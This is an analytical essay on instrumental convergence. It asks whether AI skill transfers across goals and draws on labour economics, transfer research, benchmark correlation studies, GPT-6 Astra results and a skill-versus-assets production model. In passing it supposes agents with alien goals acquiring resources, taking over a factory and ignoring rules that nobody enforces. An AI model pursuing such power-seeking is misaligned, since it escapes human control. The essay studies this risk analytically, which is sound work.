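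In an earlier version of *How general is human capital?* (2010), Gathmann and Schönberg divide graduates' wage growth from learning over ten years into three parts. About 40 percent comes from skill at particular tasks, which carries over to occupations that use those tasks. About 14 percent is tied to the occupation and is lost when workers leave it. The remaining 46 percent comes from general experience, which carries over everywhere. The published version puts the task-specific part at up to 52 percent of wage growth.

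They conclude that skills are more portable than economists had thought, since earlier work had often treated skill as lost when a worker left an occupation. For the instrumental convergence argument, the figures suggest a ratio well above that of a machine tool but below 1. Even a move to a very different occupation left a graduate with about 70 percent of his wage. But part of that wage pays for schooling, talent and attendance, so the ratio for skills learned on the job was lower.

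### Why chess lessons don't help with mathematics

While economists measure what happens to people who already have skills, psychologists have asked whether practising one activity makes people better at others. They distinguish near transfer, between closely related activities such as driving two models of car, from far transfer, between loosely related ones such as Latin and mathematics. An old psychological theory holds that transfer depends on how many elements two activities share, an idea similar to Lazear's shared weights.

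In *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, Sala and Gobet (2017) pooled experiments in which children and young adolescents learned chess, learned music or trained their working memory, the ability to hold and manipulate information for a short time. The training appeared to help. Children who received it scored higher on tests of school subjects and cognitive skills than children who didn't, by 0.34 standard deviations for chess, 0.16 for music and 0.12 for working memory.

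Most of the gain disappeared in better experiments. Children may improve because an activity is new and exciting, or because they expect to improve, so a good experiment gives the comparison group some other activity. In experiments that did this, the effect of music fell from 0.25 to 0.03 and that of working memory training from 0.18 to 0.05. The only chess study that did so found an effect of 0.10. Working memory training did improve performance on other memory tasks by about 0.45, whichever comparison was used, so the children had learned something, but it helped mainly with tasks similar to those they had practised.

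Some of this is disputed. Bigand and Tillmann (2022), in *Near and far transfer*, reanalysed the data from a later study of music by the same researchers and found a significant effect. They argue that the original analysis left out near-transfer gains for the music groups but not for the comparison groups. They still accept that far transfer is rare, and cite a review of many meta-analyses that found no effect of cognitive training on distant skills.

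Chess players score about half a standard deviation higher than other people on cognitive tests. Sala and Gobet attribute this to selection, meaning that brighter people are more likely to take up chess and do well at it. Their explanation implies that a general ability helps with chess, music and school, but they deny that practice at any one of these makes a person brighter. Their evidence therefore counts against the idea that practising narrow tasks builds general ability, at least in people, but much less against the existence of general ability.

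### How well general ability predicts performance

The best evidence that people have some general ability comes from employers' tests of job applicants. Schmidt and Hunter (1998), in *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology*, summarised 85 years of research on such tests. They report a correlation of 0.51 between scores on tests of general mental ability and later job performance, usually as rated by supervisors. That figure is for jobs of medium complexity and comes from a study of over 32,000 employees in 515 jobs. The correlation was 0.58 for professional and managerial jobs and 0.23 for completely unskilled ones.

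If a single test predicts performance in hundreds of different jobs, it presumably measures something useful in all of them. That is hard to explain if people have only separate skills with no common source.

Later work has cut the figure considerably. Current employees usually have a narrower range of scores than applicants because employers have already turned some people away. This lowers the correlation, so psychologists correct for it. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, explain that earlier researchers took the size of the correction from studies that had tested applicants and applied it to all the rest. But about 80 percent of studies tested people already in the job, whom employers had rarely chosen by that test, so their range of scores was hardly narrower. With more cautious corrections, the correlation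 falls from 0.51 to 0.31. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) obtained 0.22 using only data from this century.

Squaring these correlations gives the share of variation in performance ratings that ability accounts for, which was 26 percent on the old estimate and is about 10 or 5 percent on the new ones. The best predictors are now mostly specific to the job, such as structured interviews (0.42) and tests of job knowledge (0.40), which also supports the view that skills are tied to particular work.

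Some personnel psychologists dispute the revision, partly because supervisors' ratings may miss much of what ability contributes, including the job knowledge it helps people acquire. Even with the lower estimates, Sackett and colleagues expect the correlation to be above 0.13 in about nine out of ten settings. General ability seems to be real and useful in almost any job, but it accounts for much less of the difference between workers than psychologists believed in 1998.

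### Whether any intelligence is general

Evidence about people applies only partly to machines, because all human brains are built to much the same plan. A test that ranks people on many tasks might measure how well that plan turned out in each person, and a machine built to a different plan might have no equivalent quality. Several writers on AI go further and doubt that general intelligence exists in any form that an agent could get more of.

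The economist Robin Hanson made the point with a parody in a 2011 blog post, *The Betterness Explosion*. He imagined someone discovering a grand theory of "betterness", using it to improve himself and the theory, and soon improving everything around him until he could take over the world. Nobody worries about this, because "better" describes what people want and there's no reason to expect a single theory behind it. Hanson suspects that "intelligence" is a similar word. He argues that minds, like cities, have many parts that depend on one another, and that they improve gradually through many separate changes.

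Hanson was arguing against the idea that one AI system might suddenly improve itself far beyond all others, which is a stronger claim than convergence. If he is right, an agent can't acquire general skill all at once, and will choose the particular improvements that help most with its own goal. In a model by the economist Joshua Gans, even skill at gaining power is a separate ability. But a system could still accumulate thousands of separate skills until it was good at nearly everything. In Lazear's terms, it would score about equally high on every skill, and its transfer ratio would be close to 1 without any single generic ability behind it. Hanson has written that he finds it plausible that machines will eventually do almost all mental tasks better than people.

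François Chollet, an AI researcher, argued in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017) that all intelligence is specialised. He wrote that human and octopus brains are each suited to their own way of life, and that a human brain put into an octopus's body would probably not keep it alive for long. He also argued that much of what makes people capable lies outside their heads, in language, books and tools.

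Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) develops the idea by comparing intelligence with physical fitness. Some people are better than others at nearly every sport, so fitness is general among human beings. Yet all people are adapted to a narrow band of temperatures and pressures, and even the fittest cannot live underwater. Chollet thinks mental ability is similar. For example, people are very good at finding a short route through a set of points on a page, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest unvisited point.

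Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, holds a similar view. In a 2019 interview with Lex Fridman, he imagined a device that scrambles the fibres of the optic nerve in a fixed pattern. All the information would still reach the brain, but LeCun expects that a person would never learn to see as well as before, because the visual cortex is built for neighbouring fibres that carry neighbouring parts of the image. He says people think their intelligence is general because they cannot imagine most of the problems they are unable to solve.

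When LeCun repeated the claim in December 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree in what it learns, but argued that a brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. LeCun answered that Hassabis had left out efficiency, since a brain would be hopelessly slow at most such problems.

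They disagree more about which problems should count than about the facts. For instrumental convergence, the ones that count are those that agents with different goals would meet in the actual world. No one meets the problem of the scrambled nerve. Light from neighbouring objects arrives in neighbouring places, so a visual system that relies on this is useful to both a paperclip maker and a sand counter.

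### No free lunch

These arguments draw on a mathematical result called the no-free-lunch theorem. David Wolpert proved a version for learning in 1996, and he and William Macready proved one for search and optimisation in 1997. Roughly, any two methods do equally well on average across all possible problems, if every problem counts the same.

For example, an agent might see three of four lamps, each on or off, and have to predict the fourth. The lamps have 16 possible patterns, and whatever the first three show, the fourth is on in one pattern and off in another. So if all 16 patterns are equally likely, every method of prediction is right in exactly 8 of them. An agent that expects the fourth lamp to match most of the others does no better than one that expects the opposite.

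Now suppose that a single switch controls all four lamps half the time, and the pattern is random the rest of the time. The agent that expects a match is always right in the first case and right half the time in the second, so it is right 75 percent of the time overall. The agent that expects the opposite is right only 25 percent of the time. The theorem is still true, but it doesn't apply here because the patterns are no longer equally likely.

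The actual world is more like the second case. Objects persist, nearby things tend to be alike, and the same physical laws hold everywhere. Chollet makes this reply himself in the 2019 paper, noting that the tasks relevant to our universe are far from an even sample of all possible tasks. A mind specialised in the structure of this universe could therefore be useful for any goal within it. The theorem rules out only an intelligence that does well in every conceivable world, and the convergence argument doesn't need one.

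One set of skills won't necessarily serve every goal, because the structure that helps with one task may be missing from another. Knowing that nearby things tend to be alike helps an agent count grains of sand but does little to help it predict the digits of pi. How much structure tasks share is an empirical question, and for AI systems the evidence comes mostly from benchmarks.

### The ability to learn

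The main reply to the specialisation arguments is that they address an agent's existing skills, which may be tied to particular work, and overlook its ability to acquire new skills, which need not be. Chollet's 2019 paper uses this distinction to define a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skill over some range of tasks, given its prior knowledge, how much experience it had and how far the tasks differ from those it had met before.

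On this definition, skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can train a system to almost any level of skill at one task with enough data. If one system plays chess well after 100 games and another needs 10 million to play equally well, the first is much more intelligent.

The earlier example can include learning. The worker with skills of 10 and 2 has moved to the job where *w* is 0.3, and her output has fallen from 8.4 to 4.4. Each unit of *B* she learns adds 0.7 to her output, so she needs 5.7 units to produce what she did before. This takes nearly six months if she learns one unit a month and about six weeks if she learns four. Over the first year, she produces 89 percent of her old job's output at the slower rate and 97 percent at the faster one, starting from 52 percent in either case.

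The ability to learn also restores some of the convergence that the skill-weights model removed. In that model, the paperclip maker wanted only engineering and the pi calculator wanted only mathematics, and each unit of skill took 0.5 units of resources to acquire. Suppose each agent plans to acquire ten units of skill, and a better method of learning would halve the resources needed for both skills. The method would save each agent 2.5 units of resources, so both would want it, even though they would use it to learn different things.

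Some evidence from people fits this reply. Schmidt and Hunter found that general mental ability was the best available predictor of how much people learn on the job and in training. It also predicted performance most accurately in complex jobs, where there is presumably more to learn.

The displaced workers in Pennsylvania had six years to learn new work, and most were in their thirties and forties, yet their earnings showed little recovery after the third year. Either most of what they had lost was not skill, or people with a normal ability to learn can take a very long time to replace lost skills. An AI system might learn much faster, but that would need separate evidence.

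If only the ability to learn is general, as the reply implies, then agents with different goals have no reason to seek the same stock of skills. A system that is very good at one kind of work may have little to offer at another until it has learned the new work, which takes time and usually data, practice or teachers. An agent in a hurry therefore gets much less from such a system. In the example, the slow learner reaches only 57 percent of her old output over the first month, and the fast learner 69 percent.

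A better method of learning doesn't help an agent that has nothing left to learn, such as a pi calculator that already has the best algorithm and enough chips. And if general ability in machines resembled general ability in people, an agent that wanted more of it might not be able to get it, since the experiments with chess, music and memory training found no reliable way for people to increase it by practice. This obstacle may apply only to people, though, because developers can change a machine's design and training, which nobody can do to a brain.

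The ability to learn may also vary across subjects. Chollet's definition refers to a range of tasks, and a system may learn quickly inside the range and slowly outside it. Suppose an agent learns four units of engineering a month but only one of mathematics. If its work changes and it needs six more units of mathematics, learning them will take six months, whereas an agent with the opposite strengths would take six weeks. A better learning method would then be a specific asset too, unless it worked equally well for both subjects.

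## How far AI skill carries over between domains

Companies and researchers test leading AI models on mathematics, programming, law, science, computer use and many other subjects, and models that lead in one subject tend to do well in the rest. This could be because skill transfers between domains or because developers train their models separately in each one, and the scores would look much the same either way.

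### One score from many tests

The research organisation Epoch AI combines a model's results into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index draws on 41 benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI systems. Most models have been tested on only some of them, so a simple average would favour models tested on the easy ones. The ECI instead estimates each test's difficulty and each model's capability together, on one scale, much as examiners do to compare pupils who sat different papers. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains the method.

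The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s* × (*C* − *D*))),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *s* is the slope, or how sharply scores rise as capability increases. A model should score 50 percent when *C* equals *D*. Epoch's example uses two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. A model with a capability of 140 should score 39 percent on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, and 25 percent on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21. A model at 150 should score 59 and 72 percent. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, so a gain of 10 points is half the distance between those two models.

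Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses a formula that gives each model a single capability value for all subjects. The formula's predictions match the models' real scores very well. If models' strengths in different subjects were unrelated, the predictions would often be far from the real scores.

### What benchmark scores have in common

Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* also compares how pairs of benchmarks rank the same models, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means unrelated orders. The median is 0.73 overall, 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. A model's rank in mathematics is therefore almost as good a guide to its rank in programming as to its rank on another mathematics test.

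Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible, then repeats the process on the variation that remains. When Epoch AI applied it to the data behind the index, the first component captured about half the variation. The benchmarks that contributed most to that component all had positive and fairly similar weights, so Epoch interprets it as general capability.

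The next component was much smaller and only borderline significant. Models rank high on it if they are better at multi-step computer work, and worse at vision and advanced mathematics, than their general capability would suggest. The five highest models were all versions of Claude and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, hence the name "Claudiness".

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found a much larger common component, which explained 90 percent of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks. Batteries of human mental tests usually give 40 to 60 percent. His benchmarks are all written tests of knowledge, mathematics or short programs, while Epoch's also cover games, computer-aided design and work on a computer desktop. One component explains more when the tests are alike, so the figure depends heavily on the choice of tests. Earlier studies disagreed about the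 number of factors. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, Burnell and colleagues found three in 2023 (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), while Ilić found only one.

Krakauer also grouped the models by release date. On four benchmarks, the common component explained 92 percent of the variation among eight models released from March 2023 to March 2024, 80 percent among seven from the next six months, and 64 percent among four released after that, when developers had begun to build models that reason at length before answering. The decline could mean that models are becoming more specialised, but Krakauer accepts that four models are far too few to show it. Newer models also score close to the maximum on some of these tests, so much of the remaining difference between them may be noise.

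He sees more evidence of specialisation in the scores left over after subtracting the common component. On average, these leftovers correlate at −0.24 between benchmarks. But with five tests, the arithmetic would produce an average correlation of about −0.25 whatever the models were like. All five benchmarks have nearly the same weight in the common component, so each model's leftovers add up to about zero, and a positive leftover on one test must be offset by negative ones on others.

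Competition mathematics correlates positively with graduate-level science (0.59), and school mathematics correlates positively with short programming exercises (0.53). Some models seem relatively stronger at difficult reasoning, and others at carrying out familiar procedures.

### Why a common factor need not mean transfer

AI models' scores in different subjects can be perfectly correlated even if no skill carries over between them. Suppose a developer trains its models separately in law, chemistry and programming, and training in one subject never helps with another. Each year it spends more on all three. Its first three models score 20, 40 and 60 in law, 30, 50 and 70 in chemistry, and 40, 60 and 80 in programming. Every correlation between subjects is 1, and one component explains all the variation, because spending on all three subjects rose together.

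Krakauer tested part of this explanation by estimating how fast scores on each benchmark rose over time and subtracting the trend. The share of the common component fell from 90 to 77 percent, so the improvement of models over time doesn't fully explain it. But models released on the same day can still differ in how much computing power and data went into them, and a richer developer can afford more of both, which can make its models better at everything. Epoch AI names both training compute and release date as strong influences on its correlations. Krakauer adds that developers train on overlapping collections of internet text and try to score well on benchmarks they already know.

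Epoch AI also gives a model a score only if it has results on at least four benchmarks, which a program that only plays Go could not supply. The index therefore covers mostly models that their developers meant to be broad, so their breadth is unsurprising.

Epoch AI distinguishes a "deep" world from a "contingent" one. In a deep world, a single ability governs how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks, so raising it improves performance on all of them. In a contingent world, developers have to work on each ability separately, and models are good at many things because customers want them to be. AI history contains examples of both. AlphaGo was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else. Early large language models, which learned to predict the next word of web text, beat systems that researchers had designed for particular language tasks.

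Epoch regards Claudiness as slight evidence for a contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on multi-step programming tasks and this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

These possibilities affect instrumental convergence differently. In a contingent world, a model could still have a high transfer ratio if its developer had trained it in many separate skills, like the thousands Hanson describes. But any further improvement would come one domain at a time, so agents with different goals would again seek different improvements.

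### Training in one domain and testing in another

A direct test of transfer would take two copies of one model, give one of them extra training in mathematics only, and then compare the two on another subject, such as law. The extra training would usually be reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever behavior earned a reward. If the extra training raised the mathematics score from 40 to 60 and the law score from 50 to 55, a quarter of the gain would have carried over. Correlations between the scores of finished models cannot measure this fraction.

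Outsiders can't run the test on leading models because they don't control the training or know what it contained. Epoch AI proposes instead finding a benchmark that measures something unusual and checking whether scores on it track general capability. But nobody outside the companies knows what would be unusual for a model. Benchmarks on which top models do badly also tend to attract more attention, which creates a selection problem.

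Epoch notes that developers are investing heavily in reinforcement learning environments for particular industries, and considers this stronger evidence for a contingent world than Claudiness. A company that could improve its model at accounting by training it on mathematics would have less need to buy accounting exercises. Epoch allows that reinforcement learning might still transfer very well. A company might buy the exercises because direct practice works better, even if indirect practice also helps a good deal.

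OpenAI also reports targeted work on GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released on 17 November 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI trained the model to follow the templates that professionals supply for slides, spreadsheets and documents. It also offers a version for lawyers, Astra for Law, which scored higher than the general model on a legal benchmark. The higher score suggests that general skill doesn't carry over fully to legal work, but OpenAI describes that version as configured for lawyers, so the gain could come from better instructions or access to documents instead of more training.

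Successive releases from one company come closer to a before-and-after comparison. The testing company Artificial Analysis publishes an Intelligence Index for general intelligence and a Coding Agent Index for programming. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, scored 61 on the Intelligence Index, the same as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but gained 2 points on the Coding Agent Index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026). According to the company's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), November's GPT-6.2 Astra gained 5 points in general intelligence over GPT-6 Astra and none in coding. The cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol gained 2 points in general intelligence and lost 3 in coding.

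In a deep world, the two indexes should rise together. The evidence is modest, however. The differences are small, and the coding index tests a model together with OpenAI's coding software, Codex. Much of Sol's loss came from a 14-point drop on one test, where it was more likely than its predecessor to leave out key facts. OpenAI had designed the new models to produce shorter output, so Sol may have been brief where the test rewarded completeness. Readers also can't compare figures between the two articles, because Artificial Analysis revises its indexes. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored 61 in September and 57 in November.

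Transfer can fail outright in systems with narrower training. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, cite a claim by Felicia and colleagues that agents trained at one spatial scale fail at another, so an agent that learned surgical stitching, at the scale of centimetres, would fail at city planning, at the scale of kilometres. This has little bearing on models that have learned from most of the internet, but it shows that skill at spatial reasoning does not automatically generalize.

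The previous section identified the ability to learn as the most plausible candidate for a general skill, but tests of it also gave a discouraging result. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes EBR-bench, in which models repeatedly play a complex board game called Earthborne Rangers. As of July, Epoch saw little evidence that they learned from the experience. Two months later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which did very well on a different test of learning.

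### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, run by the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, measures how efficiently an AI system learns new skills in unfamiliar abstract environments. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, GPT-6 Astra had a headline score of 99.9 percent in September 2026. ARC Prize reported that the model beat the human baseline for efficient play on 96 percent of levels and took, on average, 51.7 percent fewer actions per level than human players.

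The headline score came from a harness called the Provider Adapter. A harness is the software that passes information to a model and carries out its actions. The same model scored 62.7 percent on ARC Prize's neutral Standard harness. Live Science reports that rival developers have no access to the adapter, and the Standard harness is the fairer basis for comparing models from different companies.

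The adapter is part of what OpenAI built, however, and the higher score does measure the model and adapter together. How much of that performance transfers depends on who supplies the adapter. An agent that could write an equally good one for itself would keep the higher score in a new environment. An agent that relied on its provider for one would keep 63 percent of its performance in an environment the provider had not prepared for.

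ARC Prize cautioned that a perfect score on its benchmark does not prove artificial general intelligence, because the environments are closed and deterministic. In a deterministic environment, the same action in the same situation always has the same result, so a player can learn a rule in a few attempts. An agent that had just taken over a paperclip factory would have to learn about suppliers and customers, who are less predictable.

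### Where leading models are strong and weak

The scores below come from tests in 2026. OpenAI measured the four percentages for its own models, and its *GPT-6 Astra* lists the percentages for the model of that name. Artificial Analysis ran the robotics test, and MirrorCode is from Epoch.

| Test | Task | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Cybersecurity | GPT-6 Astra | 100% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard mathematics | GPT-6 Astra | 98% |
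| AA-Robotics v0.1 | Basic understanding, planning and action in the physical world | GPT-6.2 Astra | 79 |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Long tasks on a computer | GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% |
| AA-AnalystAgent | Questions about spreadsheets and reports, answered correctly five times out of five | GPT-6.2 Astra | 62.5% |
| MirrorCode | Rebuilding real programs from scratch | Best model in July | 56% |

The computer-use tasks took GPT-6 Astra about 40 minutes each. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 65.7 percent and taken about 75 minutes, so models are getting better at long tasks but still fail more than a quarter of the time. The robotics score of 79 is higher than one might expect for language models, but it is weak evidence about work in a real wire mill. Artificial Analysis describes the test as a preview and is adding harder tasks, because leading models can now do most of the basic ones.

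GPT-6.2 Astra ranks second to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in factual accuracy on one of Artificial Analysis's tests, but its hallucination rate on the same test is 59 percent. This rate measures how readily a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer. A model that guesses this readily would be least reliable where it knows least, such as in a domain new to it.

The percentages in the table are not on a common scale, because each test's difficulty depends on what its designers put into it. A score of 72.6 on one test could represent more skill than 98 on another. Human performance is a better basis for comparison. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, includes nine groups of people as test-takers, from average adults to committees of experts. It also replaces Epoch's single capability with four, which gives it the same structure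 as Lazear's model, with benchmarks in place of firms.

The researchers named the skills after the benchmarks that depend on them most:

- Scientific knowledge and reasoning: the best models are above every human group. On one set of chemistry questions, the best model scored 81 percent and experts 43 percent. The researchers caution that such tests reward broad recall more than the ability to do science.
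- Agentic capabilities, meaning long tasks instead of single questions: at the end of August 2026, the best models were about level with a skilled generalist.
- Fluid intelligence, which the researchers measured with abstract puzzles: the best models had probably passed average people, but experts still led.
- Older question-answering tests: nobody has run these on current models, so the comparison is out of date.

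The four-skill version was much better than the single-skill version at predicting scores the researchers had held back. That is evidence against a purely deep world, but part of the improvement probably comes from including people in the data. Average people find the puzzles easy and the science questions almost impossible, while many models are the opposite, so no single scale can fit both. A single scale works much better when the data includes only AI models.

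The estimates are also fragile. Only 6 percent of the cells in the table of test-takers and benchmarks contain a score, and the average test-taker has about six scores. To reach a stable answer, the researchers had to assume that experts are at least as good as generalists at every skill and that new releases tend to improve on old ones. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently.

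### Whether the gaps are closing

Epoch AI publishes separate indexes for mathematics and software engineering, but its *Domain-specific ECI* explains that they can't show long-term differences in progress, so they can't show whether the gap between the two is narrowing. This is because Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 in every domain. If models had improved twice as fast in mathematics as in software engineering between those two releases, both indexes would still rise by 20 points.

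The domain indexes can show one company's models shifting relative to the rest. In Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), Claude models do better at software than their general scores predict and worse at mathematics. The mathematics gap may be narrowing, since Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 had mathematics scores within a point of their general scores. These results compare Claude with other AI models, so they can't show whether AI in general is closer to mastering mathematics than software.

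Raw percentages are also misleading because no score can exceed 100, so two skills can seem to converge because the higher score has little room to rise. GPT-6 Astra scores 98 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4 and 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a gap of about 25 points. If a later model scored 99 and 85, the gap would shrink to 14 points. But GPT-6 Astra's odds of success are 49 to 1 in mathematics and about 2.6 to 1 in computer use, a ratio of about 18. The later model's odds would be 99 to 1 and 5.7 to 1, a ratio of about 17. The ECI formula uses these odds, so by its measure the gap would hardly change.

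Even a scale of this kind depends on its assumptions. *General capability and capabilities generally* compares it to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 is not really the same increase in ability as the step from 115 to 130. To show whether the gaps are closing, researchers would need to give successive models the same tests in every domain, make the tests hard enough that no model reaches the maximum score, and compare the models with the same groups of people on each test.

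The Policy Lab's work comes closest to this. If its trends continue, the best models will outperform committees of experts at long tasks by mid-2027, and in abstract puzzles they will match experts by spring 2027 and the top human performers by mid-2028. Models are already ahead of people in scientific knowledge, so these forecasts imply that AI will catch up with experts in the domains where it now trails them within about two years. A minority of runs moved the dates by a few months to several years. The researchers also made the forecasts just before the ARC-AGI-3 result, which suggests faster progress on puzzles than they expected, at least with the provider's harness.

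### Applying skill weights to GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra's published scores of 98 in mathematics, 72.6 in computer use and 62.7 in unfamiliar puzzles (on the Standard harness) can stand in for its skills in Lazear's model. The weights below are illustrative guesses at what each agent's work involves. Calculating pi counts as the present use.

| Goal | Mathematics weight | Computer use weight | Puzzles weight | Output | Transfer ratio |
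|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating pi | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 92 | 1 |
| Counting sand | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 74 | 0.80 |
| Making paperclips | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 72 | 0.79 |

These ratios are close to the 0.8 and 0.9 assumed in the example of the three agents. With the provider's harness, the puzzle score rises to 99.9 and the ratios become 0.93 for sand and 0.87 for paperclips, so better software around the model makes the same skill more general.

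The example favours the reply in at least one way, because its scores range from 62.7 to 98 and so no choice of weights could produce a ratio below 0.64. If half the work of making paperclips were manual labour that the model could not do, output would fall to 36 and the ratio to 0.39.

Adding up weighted skills also lets strength in one compensate for weakness in another, but many projects consist of tasks that must all succeed. Suppose a project needs four tasks in a row, the model can't correct its mistakes, and success at one task doesn't affect the next. A model that succeeds at 98 percent of mathematics tasks and 72.6 percent of computer-use tasks would finish 92 percent of such projects in mathematics but only 28 percent in computer use. Its success rate in computer use is 0.74 times its rate in mathematics for a single task, and 0.30 times for four in a row.

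## Whether general skill can replace specific assets

The skill weights applied to GPT-6 Astra treated every project as a mixture of skills, but making paperclips takes more than skill. Suppose an AI system matched the best people at every mental task, so that its skill had a transfer ratio of 1 between any two projects. It might still lack a wire mill, a licence to run one, records of what past customers ordered and a supplier willing to give it credit. It also would not know that the mill's second machine jams in damp weather. These are all specific assets, and they complement skill, meaning they make it more valuable. So someone could accept that general skill transfers fully and still argue that it produces little by itself.

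### A production function with two inputs

Economists write this kind of disagreement as a production function, a formula that turns amounts of inputs into an amount of output. Let *S* be an agent's general skill and *K* its stock of specific assets. If both have equal weight, a standard form is

output = (0.5 × *S*^*r* + 0.5 × *K*^*r*)^(1/*r*), where *r* = 1 − 1/σ.

The symbol σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If specific assets become 10 percent more expensive relative to skill, a producer with an elasticity of 0.5 will use about 5 percent more skill per unit of assets, and one with an elasticity of 2 will use about 20 percent more. When σ is exactly 1, the formula above is undefined, and economists use the square root of *S* × *K* instead.

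The table holds *K* at 1 and raises *S* from 1 to 100. The last two columns then change *K*.

| Elasticity | *S* = 1 | *S* = 10 | *S* = 100 | *S* = 100, *K* doubled | *S* = 100, no *K* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 3.92 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 3.16 | 10 | 14.14 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 4.33 | 30.25 | 32.57 | 25 |

In the first row, a hundredfold increase in skill doesn't quite double output, and no further increase will. With an elasticity of 0.5, the formula simplifies to 2 / (1/*S* + 1/*K*). As *S* grows, 1/*S* shrinks towards zero and output approaches 2 × *K*, which is 2. In the last row, the same increase in skill multiplies output by about 30, and an agent with no specific assets still produces 25.

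With the low elasticity, the different-needs objection applies again even though skill is perfectly general. A paperclip maker and a pi calculator might both have a skill of 100. Doubling that skill would raise either one's output from 1.98 to 1.99, while doubling its specific assets would raise it to 3.92, so the first agent would look for a mill and the second for chips. With the high elasticity, doubling skill raises output from 30.25 to 57.3, while doubling specific assets raises it by only 8 percent. Both agents would then want more skill and care little about the machinery they lacked.

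The ceiling of 2 also depends on *K* staying at 1. The second step of the reply from general skill, that an agent can make or acquire the specific assets it needs, is a claim about how fast *K* grows. Suppose an agent has a skill of 100 and an elasticity of 0.5. If it increases *K* by 10 percent a year, it produces 5.1 after ten years. If it increases *K* by 50 percent a year, it produces 73, more than twice what the high-elasticity agent produces with *K* at 1. So even if skill is always a poor substitute for a mill, it can matter a great deal in the long run when the agent can use it to build mills quickly.

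We need to find out both how well skill replaces specific assets at a given moment and how quickly it can produce more of those assets.

### Amodei on the returns to intelligence

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, asks nearly the same question in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs as millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed, and he asks how much more such a system would get done. An air force needs planes and pilots, he writes, and hiring more pilots does little if it has run out of planes. The elasticity in that example is close to zero. He proposes studying the "marginal returns to intelligence" and lists five factors that limit them.

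- The speed of the outside world: cells, animals, machines and people respond at their own pace, and many experiments have to happen one after another.
- The need for data: particle physicists have plenty of clever theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Intrinsic complexity: some systems are chaotic, so that small errors grow until prediction fails.
- Constraints from humans: laws, clinical trial rules, habits and governments slow many projects down.
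- Physical laws: nothing travels faster than light, and computation needs a minimum amount of energy for each bit erased.

An agent could in principle get more data and human permission, just as it could get more *K*, but chaos limits what skill itself can do. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every day. An agent that measures the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely gains only about ten more days of useful forecast, since ten doublings multiply an error by about a thousand.

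Amodei includes human constraints among the complements to intelligence because a well-behaved AI would not want to break laws or hurt people. He treats an AI without such scruples as a separate subject, risk. An agent with alien goals might ignore a licensing rule. It would need permission only where somebody can enforce the rule, as a supplier can by refusing to deliver or a power company by cutting off the electricity.

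Amodei thinks the limits he lists will loosen with time. A smart enough system could develop laboratory methods that make animal experiments unnecessary, design a larger particle accelerator, or help reform clinical trials. He expects other factors to severely limit what intelligence can do at first, and AI systems to find more ways around them over time, though never around physical law. In terms of the formula, he thinks the elasticity is low in the short run and higher in the long run, and that skill also builds new *K*.

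Amodei's main evidence comes from biology. He estimates that major discoveries, usually of techniques for measuring or altering living things, come about once a year and together drive more than half of the field's progress. One example is CRISPR, a method of editing genes. Biologists had known since the 1980s of the bacterial immune system it comes from, but it took 25 years for anyone to realize that the system could be used for general gene editing. Amodei also observes that the same few researchers often make several such discoveries, and that many began as small, unfashionable projects with little money. He infers that talent was the scarce input, and that more of it could raise the rate of discovery tenfold or more.

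The CRISPR delay is good evidence for Amodei's view, because the missing piece seems to have been an idea. The repeated success of a few researchers is weaker evidence, because people who have made one great discovery also tend to have better laboratories, steadier funding and more able collaborators, all of which are specific assets. Amodei also mentions that a lack of support from other scientists often delayed promising work for years, as with mRNA vaccines. An inventor whose colleagues ignore her lacks a working relationship with them, and it isn't obvious that being cleverer would have got her one.

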